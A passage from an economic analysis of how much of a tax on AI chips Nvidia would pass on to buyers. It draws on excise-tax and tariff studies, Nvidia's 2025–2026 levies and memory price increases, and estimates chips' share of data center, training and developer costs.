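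Hospitals and insurers are large buyers that might have resisted a price increase. The Congressional Research Service replied that if these buyers had already bargained away the manufacturers' excess profits, the manufacturers would have to pass on the tax to stay in business. This argument doesn't apply to Nvidia, because hyperscalers have clearly not bargained away its profits.

The report also cites a January 2013 survey in which 42% of companies planned to raise prices and the rest were cutting costs. It treats both responses as consistent with passing on the tax, but cost cutting seems at least as consistent with absorbing it.

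Two later studies used company accounts and reached opposite conclusions:

- Huston, Wang and Wang, in *The Impact of Non-Income Taxes on Corporate Tax Avoidance*, compared device makers with other medical companies from 2010 to 2017. They found no significant fall in device makers' sales, gross margins or profits, and inferred that customers had paid most of the tax.
- Lee (2018), in *Impact of the excise tax on firm R&D and performance*, compared device makers with other high-tech companies from 2006 to 2015. Lee found that the tax reduced sales, gross margins, earnings and research spending.

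Lee's result is closer to what the monopoly formulas predict. Under those formulas, a device maker with a 75% gross margin would pass on only 13% to 25% of a small tax charged as a percentage of the price if its demand curve lay between the straight-line and exponential cases. Investors also seem to have expected manufacturers to lose from the tax. Huston and colleagues found that device makers' shares fell when the government issued the final rules and rose on news that Congress would suspend the tax.

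The tax was probably too small for company accounts to settle the question. About half of US production was exempt, mostly because it was exported. According to the Congressional Research Service, the tax would have cost US producers about 0.7% of their revenue even if they had absorbed all of it. Ordinary changes in sales and product mix can easily hide an effect of that size, and the law that created the tax also increased demand for devices by expanding health insurance. The two studies' different comparison groups could explain much of their disagreement.

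The tax was also hard to administer. Manufacturers that distributed their own devices, or sold them to related companies, had to work out a wholesale price, as Google would have to do for its TPUs. In the first half of 2013, the government collected $913 million, about a quarter less than expected.

### Tariffs on washing machines

The 2018 US tariffs on washing machines from almost every country show that the price of an untaxed product can rise as well. Flaaen, Hortaçsu and Tintelnot (2020) found in *The Production Relocation and Price Effects of US Trade Policy* that washer prices rose by nearly 12%. Dryer prices rose by about the same percentage, even though dryers were not subject to the tariffs.

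Many households buy a washer and dryer together. If each costs $800, a 12% increase in both adds $192 to the price of the pair, and half of that is on the dryer, which had no tariff. Domestic brands also raised their prices. Including the increases on dryers and domestic brands, the working paper version of *The Production Relocation and Price Effects of US Trade Policy* estimated a tariff elasticity of 110% to 230%, which means a 10% tariff would raise consumer prices by 11% to 23%.

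Nvidia could likewise recover part of a GPU tax by charging more for the rest of the rack. A study would then understate what buyers paid if it looked only at GPU prices, or if it used the untaxed equipment to estimate what would have happened without the tax.

Earlier duties on washers had little effect on prices because they covered only one country at a time. After the 2012 duties on South Korea, manufacturers moved production to China, and US prices fell. After the 2016 duties on China, they moved it again, to other countries, and prices changed only slightly. Washer manufacturers could relocate within a few years because they had other places to assemble the machines, while Nvidia has fewer alternatives because it depends on TSMC.

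### How closely these cases resemble AI chips

The table compares the main cases. The entries on room to expand output and the margins given in words are rough judgments. The motor fuel margin is the estimate for refining between 1972 and 1997. The spirits margin assumes a price of 1.5 times marginal cost, which Conlon and Rao consider typical.

| Product | Sellers | Margin | Room to expand output | Tax or cost | Pass-through rate |
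|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | A few manufacturers | High | Yes | Specific | About 86% |
| Soft drinks in Philadelphia | A few large brands, many stores | Low for stores | Yes | Specific | 97% |
| Spirits in three states | Many brands and stores | About 33% | Yes | Specific | 125% to 176% |
| Motor fuel | Several refiners | About 10% | Usually | Specific | About 100%, possibly less when supply is tight |
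| Cement | A few plants per region | 57%, perhaps overstated | Usually | Energy cost | 100% to 181% |
| Electricity in Spain | A few large generators | Varies by plant | Usually | Carbon cost | About 100% |
| Medical devices | A few large companies for advanced products | High for advanced products | Yes | 2.3% ad valorem | Disputed |
| Washing machines | A few large brands | Moderate | Yes | Ad valorem tariff | 110% to 230% (tariff elasticity) |
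| AI chips | One dominant company | About 75% | Little in the short run | Either type | Unknown |

Several things push these estimates toward 100% or higher. Many of the sellers had little profit to give up and could expand output without raising their cost per unit. Most of the taxes covered every local seller, which made it easier for each to raise prices. Stores that change prices in whole dollars can raise them by more than the amount of a small tax. Because most of the taxes were specific, the studies don't measure the effect of high margins on an ad valorem tax.

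The chip shortage makes these pass-through estimates a weak guide. If Nvidia's prices already match demand to supply, an estimate from spirits or cement would be far too high for chips. If Nvidia is rationing chips, pass-through could be 100%, as in many of these studies, but the reason would be rationing, which buyers of soda and cement did not face.

Even without a shortage, estimates from low-margin industries are hard to apply to AI chips. In the Ganapati study, a 1% increase in marginal cost raised the price by an average of 0.6%. In dollar terms, a $1 increase raised it by 70 cents. The two figures are close because the average price was only 1.15 times marginal cost.

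A price rise of 70 cents per dollar of added cost and one of 0.6% for each 1% increase in cost are very different for a chip that sells for $40,000 and costs $10,000 to make. If a 20% ad valorem tax acts like a $2,000 cost increase, the first would raise the price to $41,400, a pass-through rate of 20%, and the second would raise it to about $44,600, a rate of 62%. Data from industries with thin margins cannot show which figure is closer for a chip that sells for four times its cost.

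## How have AI chip sellers responded to levies and cost increases so far?

When memory became much more expensive in 2026, Nvidia planned price increases that seem to have been about 2.3 times the rise in its costs. This is the best evidence so far of how it might respond to a tax, but demand for its chips was also growing, which probably explains part of the planned increases. The US government has also imposed two levies on AI chips, a 15% fee on sales to China and a 25% tariff. Both affected too few sales to show who would bear a broader tax.

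### The 15% fee on sales to China

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in exchange for export licenses. For Nvidia, the chip was the H20. The fee worked like an ad valorem tax charged on the full price the buyer paid. Nvidia would have had to charge $117.65 to keep $100, so the fee was equivalent to a 17.6% tax on the seller's pre-tax price.

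Morningstar, an investment research firm, called the fee a tax on gross margin, which suggests that Nvidia would bear it. The Tax Policy Center expected prices in China to rise. Under the earlier formulas, a monopolist that charges $100 for a chip that costs $25 to make would raise its price to $102 with a straight-line demand curve and $104 with an exponential one. Buyers would then bear 14% to 28% of the fee, which is closer to Morningstar's view.

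Nvidia had even less reason to raise the price of the H20s already in stock. It had written them off when the government restricted exports, so selling one cost it almost nothing extra, and the fee on those chips was close to a tax on pure profit.

There were hardly any sales against which to test these predictions. In August 2025, Nvidia left H20 shipments to China out of its revenue forecast. H20 sales were about $50 million in the October quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call, out of total revenue of $57.0 billion. The fee on those sales would have been at most $7.5 million. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year.

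In its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), NVIDIA blamed the missing orders on geopolitics and stronger competition in China. Prices quoted to Chinese buyers during this period are therefore weak evidence of who pays the fee, because they show what NVIDIA hoped to charge, and a buyer who turns down a quote pays none of the fee.

### The 25% tariff of January 2026

The January 2026 tariff applies to chips such as Nvidia's H200 but exempts chips for US data centers. In practice, it falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. The tariff therefore gives Nvidia no direct reason to charge US data center buyers more. It could affect US prices indirectly by changing how many chips go to China, but few have gone there.

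In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress said that H200 sales to China lowered the company's gross margin and made up less than 1% of data center revenue in the July quarter. That revenue was $89 billion, so the sales were worth less than $890 million.

Nvidia's margin would fall whether it absorbed the tariff or passed it all on to Chinese buyers, so the lower margin doesn't show who paid. Suppose a chip sells for $100 without the tariff and costs $25 to make, and Nvidia records the tariff as a cost. If Nvidia adds the full tariff to the price, it charges $125 and has costs of $50, so its margin falls from 75% to 60%. If it absorbs the tariff, it still charges $100 but pays $20 of that to the government, so its margin falls to 55%. Telling these cases apart requires the H200's margin without the tariff, which Nvidia doesn't publish.

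More data from China seem unlikely soon. In its November forecast, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data center computing products there.

A wider chip tariff, under discussion since August 2026, would be a better test if it covered chips for US data centers. But if it took effect in early 2027, it would coincide with price increases Nvidia had already planned because of memory costs.

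### The memory price shock

In August 2026, the companies that build servers for Microsoft, Google and Oracle told some of Nvidia's largest customers that many servers containing its chips would cost over 15% more, according to *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026). The increases apply to systems shipped from early 2027, including those with Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and vary by chip generation and amount of memory.

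Four days after that report, Kress said memory prices would rise further in 2027. The company lowered its gross margin forecasts and has since kept to the lower figures.

| Period | August 2026 forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter ending July 2026 | – | 75.0% (actual) |
| Quarter ending October 2026 | 73.5% to 74.5% | 74.8% (actual) |
| Quarter ending January 2027 | 71% to 72% | 71% to 72% |
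| Fiscal 2028, roughly calendar 2027 | 72% to 73% | 72% to 73% |

Nvidia gave the January forecast in its November results. *英伟达财报电话会* (刘蕊, 2026), a Chinese account of the November earnings call, reports that the fiscal 2028 forecast was unchanged and that the October margin beat expectations because of the mix of products sold.

The forecasts imply a delay before buyers pay for higher memory costs. In the January quarter, production costs would rise from about 25 cents to 28.5 cents per dollar of sales. Kress expects margins to recover somewhat in the following quarter, when "executed price increases" take effect. Until then, Nvidia bears most or all of the added cost. Nvidia might recover a tax sooner, because even fixed-price contracts often let the seller add new taxes to the bill.

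### How much the price rose for each dollar of added cost

Suppose Nvidia sells equipment for $100 that costs $25 to make, a 75% margin. If the price rises by 15% and the margin falls to 72.5%, the middle of Nvidia's forecast, the new cost is 27.5% of $115, or $31.63. The price has risen by $15 and the cost by $6.63, so the price increase is about 2.3 times the cost increase. For a specific tax, that would be a pass-through rate of about 230%.

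The table compares this with other ways Nvidia could have responded to the same cost increase.

| Price rise per $1 of added cost | New price | Gross margin | Gross profit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100.00 | 68.4% | $68 |
| $0.50, as with straight-line demand | $103.31 | 69.4% | $72 |
| $1, dollar for dollar | $106.63 | 70.3% | $75 |
| $2.26, implied by the forecasts | $115.00 | 72.5% | $83 |
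| $4, which keeps the margin at 75% | $126.50 | 75.0% | $95 |

*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that Nvidia attributes its lower margin to absorbing cost increases. In this calculation, the percentage margin falls, but Nvidia's gross profit per unit rises from $75 to $83. Nvidia absorbs part of the increase only in the sense that it doesn't raise the price enough to keep its margin at 75%.

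Investors watch Nvidia's margin closely. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* called the lower margin forecast the only blemish in the August results. Passing on cost increases dollar for dollar would have reduced the margin to about 70%, so Nvidia may have raised prices by more than its costs rose, partly to limit the fall.

The ratio of 2.3 is approximate because "more than 15% in many cases" doesn't give an average. The ratio would be 1.9 if prices rose 10% on average, and 2.5 if they rose 20%. For a 15% price increase, it ranges from 2.1 to 2.5 across the margin forecast. At a 72.5% margin, any average price increase above about 3.5% would exceed the increase in cost.

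If Nvidia responded to a tax in the same way, a 20% ad valorem tax on a $40,000 chip that costs $10,000 to make would raise the buyer's price by about $4,500. That is a pass-through rate of 61%, compared with 15% to 29% for straight-line and exponential demand. An $8,000 specific tax would raise the price by about $18,000. But several features of the memory shock make it risky to apply the ratio to a tax.

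### What else could explain the increase

The reported increases are for whole servers, which include parts Nvidia doesn't make. Server builders also buy memory and storage, which have become more expensive too. Suppose Nvidia's products make up $80 of the price of a $100 server. If the builder's own costs account for $5 of a $15 increase, Nvidia's price has risen by 12.5% and the ratio is 2.1. If they account for $10, Nvidia's price has risen by only 6.3% and the ratio is 1.5.

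The ratio also depends on product mix. The 75% margin comes from a period when Nvidia sold mostly Blackwell systems, but in fiscal 2028 it will sell many more Rubin systems. According to Kress, Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt of data center capacity rises from $25 billion with Blackwell to $40 billion with Vera Rubin, which includes more types of equipment. If the new mix lowers the fiscal 2028 margin by one point, memory costs explain less of the fall and the ratio rises to 2.7. If it raises the margin by one point, the ratio is 1.9. A one-point difference is plausible, because the October margin was 0.8 points above the midpoint of the forecast.

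The calculation also uses average cost, while the pass-through formulas use the cost of making one more chip. Nvidia will have bought some of its 2027 memory at earlier, lower prices, but an additional chip may need memory at the latest price.

At Bernstein's forecast of $53 per gigabyte, the memory in one Rubin GPU would cost about $10,400 more than at $17. A 15% increase on a $55,000 GPU is $8,250, or about 80 cents for each added dollar of forecast memory cost. Bernstein's forecast may be too high, but the ratio of price increase to cost increase could fall below 1 if cost is measured this way.

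How much memory Nvidia has bought at older prices is unclear. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* lists $87 billion of supply and capacity commitments for fiscal 2028 as of July 2026, while the company's forecasts imply production costs of about $200 billion for that fiscal year. Some parts bought earlier will also go into fiscal 2028 products, but Nvidia probably still had a lot to buy after prices rose.

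Growing demand is the biggest problem with comparing the rise in memory costs to a tax. A tax would raise costs without increasing demand for chips, but memory became expensive largely because companies wanted more AI chips. Kress called tight memory supply "a symptom of the same demand surge" that is driving Nvidia's growth.

Demand alone could produce a similar ratio. In the earlier example of scarce memory, there is enough memory for 100 chips, which sell for $40,000 each, and the memory makers receive $15,000 per chip. Suppose every buyer becomes willing to pay 15% more. The price that sells 100 chips rises to $46,000. The last chip now adds $23,000 to Nvidia's revenue instead of $20,000, so the memory makers can raise their price to $18,000 per chip. The chip's price has risen by twice as much as its memory cost, but the higher memory cost caused none of the price increase.

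Ford and King attribute the price increases to memory costs, and Shilov links Nvidia's revised pricing for fiscal 2028 to rising costs. Nvidia and its server builders may have explained the price changes to customers this way, but that doesn't show what Nvidia would have charged if memory costs had risen while demand stayed the same.

The shock also raised costs for Nvidia's rivals. Ford and King point out that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta need memory from the same three suppliers for their in-house chips. Customers therefore could not avoid the shock by switching accelerators. Switching would not avoid an excise on every AI chip either, but it could avoid one that exempted in-house chips.

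### Had Nvidia been charging less than buyers would pay?

In the model where factories are full and the price already matches demand to supply, a moderate cost increase doesn't raise the price. For Nvidia to raise its price without losing sales, demand must have grown or the price must have been below the clearing price to begin with, and probably both.

Kress said on December 1, more than three months after customers learned of the price increases, that demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). Unless she meant only orders at the old prices, even the higher prices are too low to bring demand down to supply.

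The way Nvidia allocates chips also suggests rationing. 刘蕊 reports that Nvidia says it charges all customers the same price and gives priority to those whose data centers and funding are ready. A company selling at the market-clearing price would not need such a rule, because the price would determine who bought the chips.

The claim of a single price seems to conflict with the discounts that hyperscalers get on servers, although some of those may come from server builders. Nvidia also gives some large customers more time to pay. Its average collection time rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter. At an interest rate of 6%, an extra 15 days amounts to a discount of only about 0.25%.

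Rents on existing chips have risen by much more than 15%. Kress said in November that some customers had renewed multi-year contracts for Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, at up to twice the original price. Rents for the B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch. A cloud company that expects to keep earning those rents has good reason to accept a 15% increase in the price of new servers. But doubling was the upper limit for the Hopper renewals, and rents may fall once more chips arrive.

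Huang said in August that he had heard companies were earning back their investment in less than a year. If so, a 15% price increase would add less than two months to the payback period, even if chips were the entire cost of a data center. His claim is secondhand and he sells the chips, but it fits with the long waits for new systems.

Sales also show little sign that higher prices are discouraging data center customers. In November, Nvidia raised its forecast for fiscal 2028 revenue growth from 70% to 75%, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). By contrast, Nvidia said high memory and system prices had slowed consumer PC sales.

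Part of the forecast growth in data center revenue may reflect higher prices. A Bernstein analyst raised this in August, but Huang didn't say how much was due to prices. If prices rise by 15% on average, 75% more revenue would mean only about 52% more equipment. If customers' forecasts of a doubling were based on the old prices, demand would exceed supply by 31%, compared with the 14% to 18% calculated earlier from revenue alone.

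It is less clear why Nvidia waited for memory costs to rise before charging more. Customers that depend on Nvidia for future chip allocations may accept a price increase more readily when they can see a reason for it. Nvidia may also worry less about losing customers to their own in-house chips when those chips are getting more expensive too. A tax would be an equally visible reason to raise prices. If Nvidia sets prices this way, it would probably pass on most or all of a modest tax during a shortage.

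However, the 2027 price increases could reduce the share of a tax that Nvidia can pass on. In the earlier rationing example, Nvidia charged $30,000 for a chip with a clearing price of $40,000, so it could pass on a 20% tax in full. If it has already raised its price to $34,500 and the clearing price hasn't changed, adding the full tax would bring the total to $41,400, and Nvidia couldn't sell every chip at that price. To keep the total at $40,000, it would have to lower its own price to $33,333, and the pass-through rate would be about 83%.

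## What share of the cost of training and serving frontier models is chips?

The pass-through rate determines how much more a buyer pays for each taxed chip. The tax's effect on the cost of a model also depends on chips' share of that cost, which varies widely with what else the total includes. Chips make up roughly 60% of the price of a server, 40% of the yearly cost of a data center, and 20% of the research budget of a developer that rents its computing power. These shares count chips at the price buyers pay, most of which is Nvidia's profit.

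### From the chip to the server

Besides GPUs, a server contains CPUs, ordinary memory, circuit boards, power supplies and the links between chips. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compares the prices of Nvidia servers with the price of eight GPUs bought separately. In three generations of chips from before 2022, the server cost 1.54 to 1.69 times as much as its GPUs. At the average ratio of 1.64, the GPUs account for 61% of the server's price. A cost breakdown of a later H100 server implies 71%.

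In Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), Bernstein estimates that the computing equipment in Nvidia's GB200 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell GPUs, costs $3.4 million. The building, power and cooling add $2.5 million per rack. GPUs account for 39% of the combined $5.9 million, which is $2.3 million per rack or about $32,000 per GPU. They therefore make up 68% of the cost of the computing equipment, which seems to include networking.

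GPUs make up only about half the cost of the newer Rubin rack, based on Morgan Stanley's prices. The two banks may divide a rack's cost differently, but the other parts have also become more expensive, particularly the CPUs' memory.

### A one-gigawatt data center

Servers account for 60% of the yearly cost of a typical data center with one gigawatt of power for its computing equipment, according to a May 2026 model by Epoch AI. The model assumes that a US hyperscaler owns the site and fills it with GB200 racks. The total cost is $8.5 billion a year. The site costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

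To add a one-time purchase to a yearly running cost, Epoch AI converts the purchase into an annualized cost. It multiplies the price by a capital recovery factor, which gives the constant yearly payment that repays the purchase, with a return on capital, over the equipment's working life. For a return of r and a life of n years,

capital recovery factor = r ÷ [1 − (1 + r)^−n]

For example, equipment that costs $100, lasts five years and has to earn 6.4% a year requires a payment of $24 a year, so its factor is 0.24. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the building, which lasts longer.

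The table's amounts for the other parts are approximate and are calculated from these factors and the published totals. The electricity figure is based on Epoch AI's assumptions that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, cooling and power losses add 14%, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Part | Purchase cost | Yearly cost | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
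| Servers | $21 billion | $5.1 billion | 60% |
| Networking | $3 billion | $0.7 billion | 8% |
| Building and power connections | $14 billion | $1.8 billion | 21% |
| Electricity | – | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Other running costs | – | $0.3 billion | 4% |

Servers and networking together cost about $24 billion, close to Kress's figure of $25 billion in potential Nvidia revenue per gigawatt of Blackwell equipment. The model leaves out sales tax on the equipment, on the assumption that state exemptions apply.

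Servers are about 56% of the purchase cost but 60% of the yearly cost because they need replacing sooner than the building does. The yearly cost therefore depends heavily on how long they last. In the $100 example, the payment rises to $38 a year if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $18 if it lasts seven. Epoch AI estimates that the whole data center would cost about $13 billion a year with a three-year equipment life and $7 billion with a seven-year life. If the other costs stay the same, servers would be about 70% of the total at three years and 54% at seven.

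Rising rents for A100s suggest that chips have a longer useful life, but those rents reflect a shortage, and older chips could become uneconomical sooner once newer ones are easy to get.

### Why Bernstein's 39% is consistent with Epoch AI's 60%

Bernstein's figure covers only GPUs, while Epoch AI's covers whole servers. When both figures include all computing and networking equipment, the shares of the purchase cost are much closer, at 58% for Bernstein and about 64% for Epoch AI. In Bernstein's breakdown, networking is about 13% of capital spending, CPUs 3% and storage 1% to 1.5%. Mechanical and electrical systems, such as generators, transformers and cooling, make up close to a third.

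The other difference is that Bernstein's 39% is a share of capital spending, not of yearly cost. Bernstein estimates $35 billion per gigawatt, including about $13.7 billion of GPUs. With Epoch AI's capital recovery factors and running costs, the GPUs would cost $3.3 billion of the $7.7 billion yearly total, or 43%. Bernstein assumes a much higher electricity price, 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would lower the share to 39%. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon also notes that servers and networking make up a larger share of the true economic cost than of capital spending, because they depreciate faster.

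Chips designed for a single customer, such as Google's TPUs, would make up a smaller share of the cost. Bernstein assumes their sellers earn gross margins of around 50%, compared with about 70% for Nvidia. If such a chip costs as much to make as a GPU, its price is 40% lower, and chips make up about 28% of capital spending and 31% of yearly cost.

With Rubin, at Kress's figure of $40 billion per gigawatt, the site in Epoch AI's model would cost about $54 billion. That is within Nvidia's estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, which Bernstein interpreted as a forecast for future chips. Computing equipment would be 78% of the yearly cost, up from 68%. But if GPUs account for only half of the equipment cost, they would be 39% of the yearly cost, about the same as with Blackwell.

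### A training run

A training run uses part of a data center for a few weeks or months, so if the developer owns the data center, the chips' share of the run's cost is about the same as their share of the data center's yearly cost.

Cottier and colleagues measured the cost of a run more narrowly, for 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. Each was among the ten that had used the most computing power when it came out. They estimated what the hardware was worth when training began, assumed that it lost about 28% of its value each year as better chips arrived, and counted the value lost during the run as the hardware cost. OpenAI's GPT-4 needed hardware that cost $800 million to buy, but the run cost only $40 million, including energy.

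On average, AI accelerators made up 44% of the cost of hardware and energy. The rest of the server made up 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%. This split depends heavily on two assumptions. The researchers set networking at 19% of hardware costs for every model, and they divided server costs between chips and other parts using the three price comparisons described above. These assumptions and the energy share are enough to calculate a chip share of about 45%.

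The 44% figure for chips also leaves out the building. Hardware and electricity are about 75% of the yearly cost in Epoch AI's 2026 model, so including everything else would reduce the chips' share to about 33%. Newer data suggest that servers account for somewhat more of the cost. They are about 80% of hardware and electricity costs in the 2026 model, compared with 73% in the older data, while networking is 11% instead of 17%. Energy is 9% in both. Some of the shift may be because the GB200 rack includes links between GPUs that older clusters needed separate networking for.

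A developer that rents its hardware also pays the cloud company's margin, so chips are a smaller part of its bill. Cottier and colleagues found that cloud rental prices were on average about twice their estimate of the cost of owning the hardware. Part of that gap arises because the estimate left out the building and other running costs. With those included, rents would have been around 1.5 times the full cost, and large developers usually negotiate rates below the listed ones. If a quarter of the rent is the cloud company's profit and chips are 40% of its costs, chips are 30% of what the developer pays.

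### Most research computing goes to other work

The training cost a company reports for a model often covers only the final run, which produces the released version. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and that final runs accounted for 9.6% of it. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their research computing costs when they went public in January 2026.

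Before a final run, companies test ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train models that they never release. Research uses chips less efficiently because they sit idle between experiments and after failed jobs, while engineers work hard to keep them busy during a final run. Final runs could therefore account for a larger share of calculations than of spending.

Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the Chinese companies' final training runs from the number of calculations each model required, using assumptions about how efficiently the chips worked and the hourly cost of a GPU. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, and without them its share falls to about 12%, with a plausible range of 6% to 24%.

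These shares are much lower than the older research implied. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run, so the final run would be 25% to 83% of the total. They based this on a few models from 2020 to 2022 and on Meta's computing infrastructure. They were estimating the cost of a single model, whereas the newer figures cover all of a company's research, including work that contributes to later models or to none. Companies' computing capacity has also grown faster than their largest training runs. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, though Epoch expected training runs to start growing again.

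Experiments and final runs use the same kinds of data centers, so chips make up a similar share of the cost of both. If chips are 30% of the rent, they accounted for about $150 million of the cost of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 and about $1.5 billion of the cost of all its research computing.

### Adding staff and other costs

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra, including experiments and the pay of researchers and engineers. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of the cost, staff 29% to 49% and energy 2% to 6%. AI chips were about half of the hardware cost, or roughly 23% to 31% of the total. Leaving out stock-based pay reduces the staff share to between 19% and 33% and raises the chip share to between 30% and 37%.

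Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, 49%, which the researchers consider unusual. Its paper listed 941 contributors, many of whom may have done little work on it, and TPUs cost Google much less than GPUs would have.

More recent figures cover whole companies. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of how three of them divided their spending in 2025.

| Company and period | Total costs | Research computing | Serving | Staff | Other |
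|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30%, including other costs | – |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

The Anthropic row relies on press reports of projections the company made near the end of the year. The other two rows use listing documents and are more reliable, but both companies are far smaller than the leading developers.

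In these data, computing is 75% of the cost of research computing and staff at MiniMax and 72% at Z.ai. At Anthropic it is at least 59%, a minimum because the calculation includes all staff and other costs, some of which may not be for research. If computing is about two-thirds of a research budget and chips are 30% of the cost of renting it, chips are about 20% of the budget.

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing give better figures for 2026. In the first half of the year, it spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure and had an operating loss of $693 million on $16.286 billion of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Computing was therefore 53% of its operating costs of about $17.0 billion. In the September quarter, computing cost nearly $10 billion, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's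 compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That was about 57% of operating costs of $17.5 billion. Those costs included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Without that charge, computing would be 64% of operating costs.

These shares are lower than the 70% that Epoch AI's table implies for 2025, but the difference may be mostly accounting. The 2025 total comes from a projected loss before depreciation and amortization, and may leave out costs that the 2026 filings include. Computing costs have been growing fast. Anthropic spent just $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You. Computing could have become a smaller share only if pay and other costs grew even faster.

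Chips can become a smaller share of a computing bill during a shortage, because the extra rent goes to the cloud company and doesn't change what the chips cost. According to Anthropic's filing, about half of its computing costs in the September quarter, $5.0 billion, were for short-term commitments, which the company says cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts.

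Less is public about OpenAI. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, puts its 2025 costs at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. This is consistent with computing being about half of its costs, but OpenAI also rents computing power from other companies, and some of its payments to Microsoft may be for something else. The share could be higher now, since OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

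At 57% of all costs, with chips at 30% of the rent, chips would account for about 17% of Anthropic's spending.

### Serving users

Serving uses similar data centers, so chips should again be about 40% of the cost for a company that owns its hardware and 30% for one that rents. The cost per request depends heavily on how much of the time the chips are in use, because an idle chip costs almost as much to own as one in use.

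Suppose a group of requests costs $1.00 to serve in Epoch AI's data center, including $0.40 for chips. The equipment there draws 71% of its maximum power on average. The table shows how the cost changes if the data center handles more or fewer requests, assuming that electricity use rises and falls with the number of requests and all other costs stay fixed.

| Average use of capacity | Cost of the same requests | Chip cost | Chips' share |
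|---|---|---|---|
| 35.5% | $1.93 | $0.80 | 41% |
| 71% | $1.00 | $0.40 | 40% |
| 90% | $0.80 | $0.32 | 39% |

Halving the use of the data center doubles the chip cost per request but raises the chips' share of the total by only about a point, because the building and the rest of the server also cost twice as much per request. The share would change even less if idle chips still drew some power. A developer that reserves capacity for years also pays for idle hours, while one that rents by the hour can leave that cost to the cloud company but usually pays a higher hourly rate.

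Accounts can understate the cost of older chips used for serving. A company that has written off its A100s records no further expense for them, but it gives up the rent it could have earned by leasing them out.

Chips make up a smaller share of the price users pay than of the cost of serving them. Anthropic's gross margin was reportedly 40% in 2025, from which Epoch AI infers that serving took 60 cents of each dollar of revenue. If chips were 30% of that cost, they took 18 cents of each dollar.

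### Low, central and high estimates

The table gives rounded estimates based on the figures above. For a data center, the low estimate reflects cheaper in-house chips and the high one a three-year equipment life. For rented hardware, the central estimate is based on the cloud company keeping a quarter of the rent as profit, the low estimate on a third, and the high estimate on a fifth. The last two rows multiply the shares for rented hardware by computing's share of the budget, which is 60% to 75% for research and 50% to 70% for the whole company.

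The second row applies to a tax on all the servers and networking equipment. Every other row counts only the AI chips.

| Share of | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a server or rack | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Yearly cost of a data center, counting all servers and networking | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Yearly cost of a data center | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Training run or request served, on owned hardware | 30% | 40% | 50% |
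| Training run or request served, on rented hardware | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Research budget including staff, on rented hardware | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| All costs of a developer that rents | 10% | 17% | 28% |

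## How much would a given tax rate raise the cost of compute and of training?

If Nvidia passed on a 10% tax on AI chips in full, computing would cost a data center's owner about 3.6% more. Developing a frontier model would cost around 2% more, because much of that money goes to staff. If factories had room to expand and demand for chips followed a straight line, computing would cost less than 0.5% more. All of these results come from one formula:

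percentage rise in cost = percentage rise in the chip's price × chips' share of the cost

### Where the formula comes from

Let A be what the owner of a data center pays for its AI chips, and let k be the capital recovery factor, which converts that purchase into a yearly charge. Everything else, from the rest of the servers to the building and the electricity, costs Z a year. The total yearly cost is

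C = kA + Z

If the price of chips rises by a fraction a, the owner pays a × kA more each year. This raises the yearly cost C by a fraction a × (kA/C), where kA/C is chips' share of that cost. The data center does as much computing as before, so the cost of a GPU-hour (one GPU running for one hour) rises by the same percentage.

The rise in the chip's price depends on the tax rate, r, and the pass-through rate, ρ:

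a = ρr/(1 + r − ρr)

With full pass-through, a equals r. With partial pass-through, a is slightly below ρ × r, because the tax is a percentage of the seller's price, which the seller has lowered. For example, a 10% tax with 50% pass-through raises the buyer's price by 4.8%.

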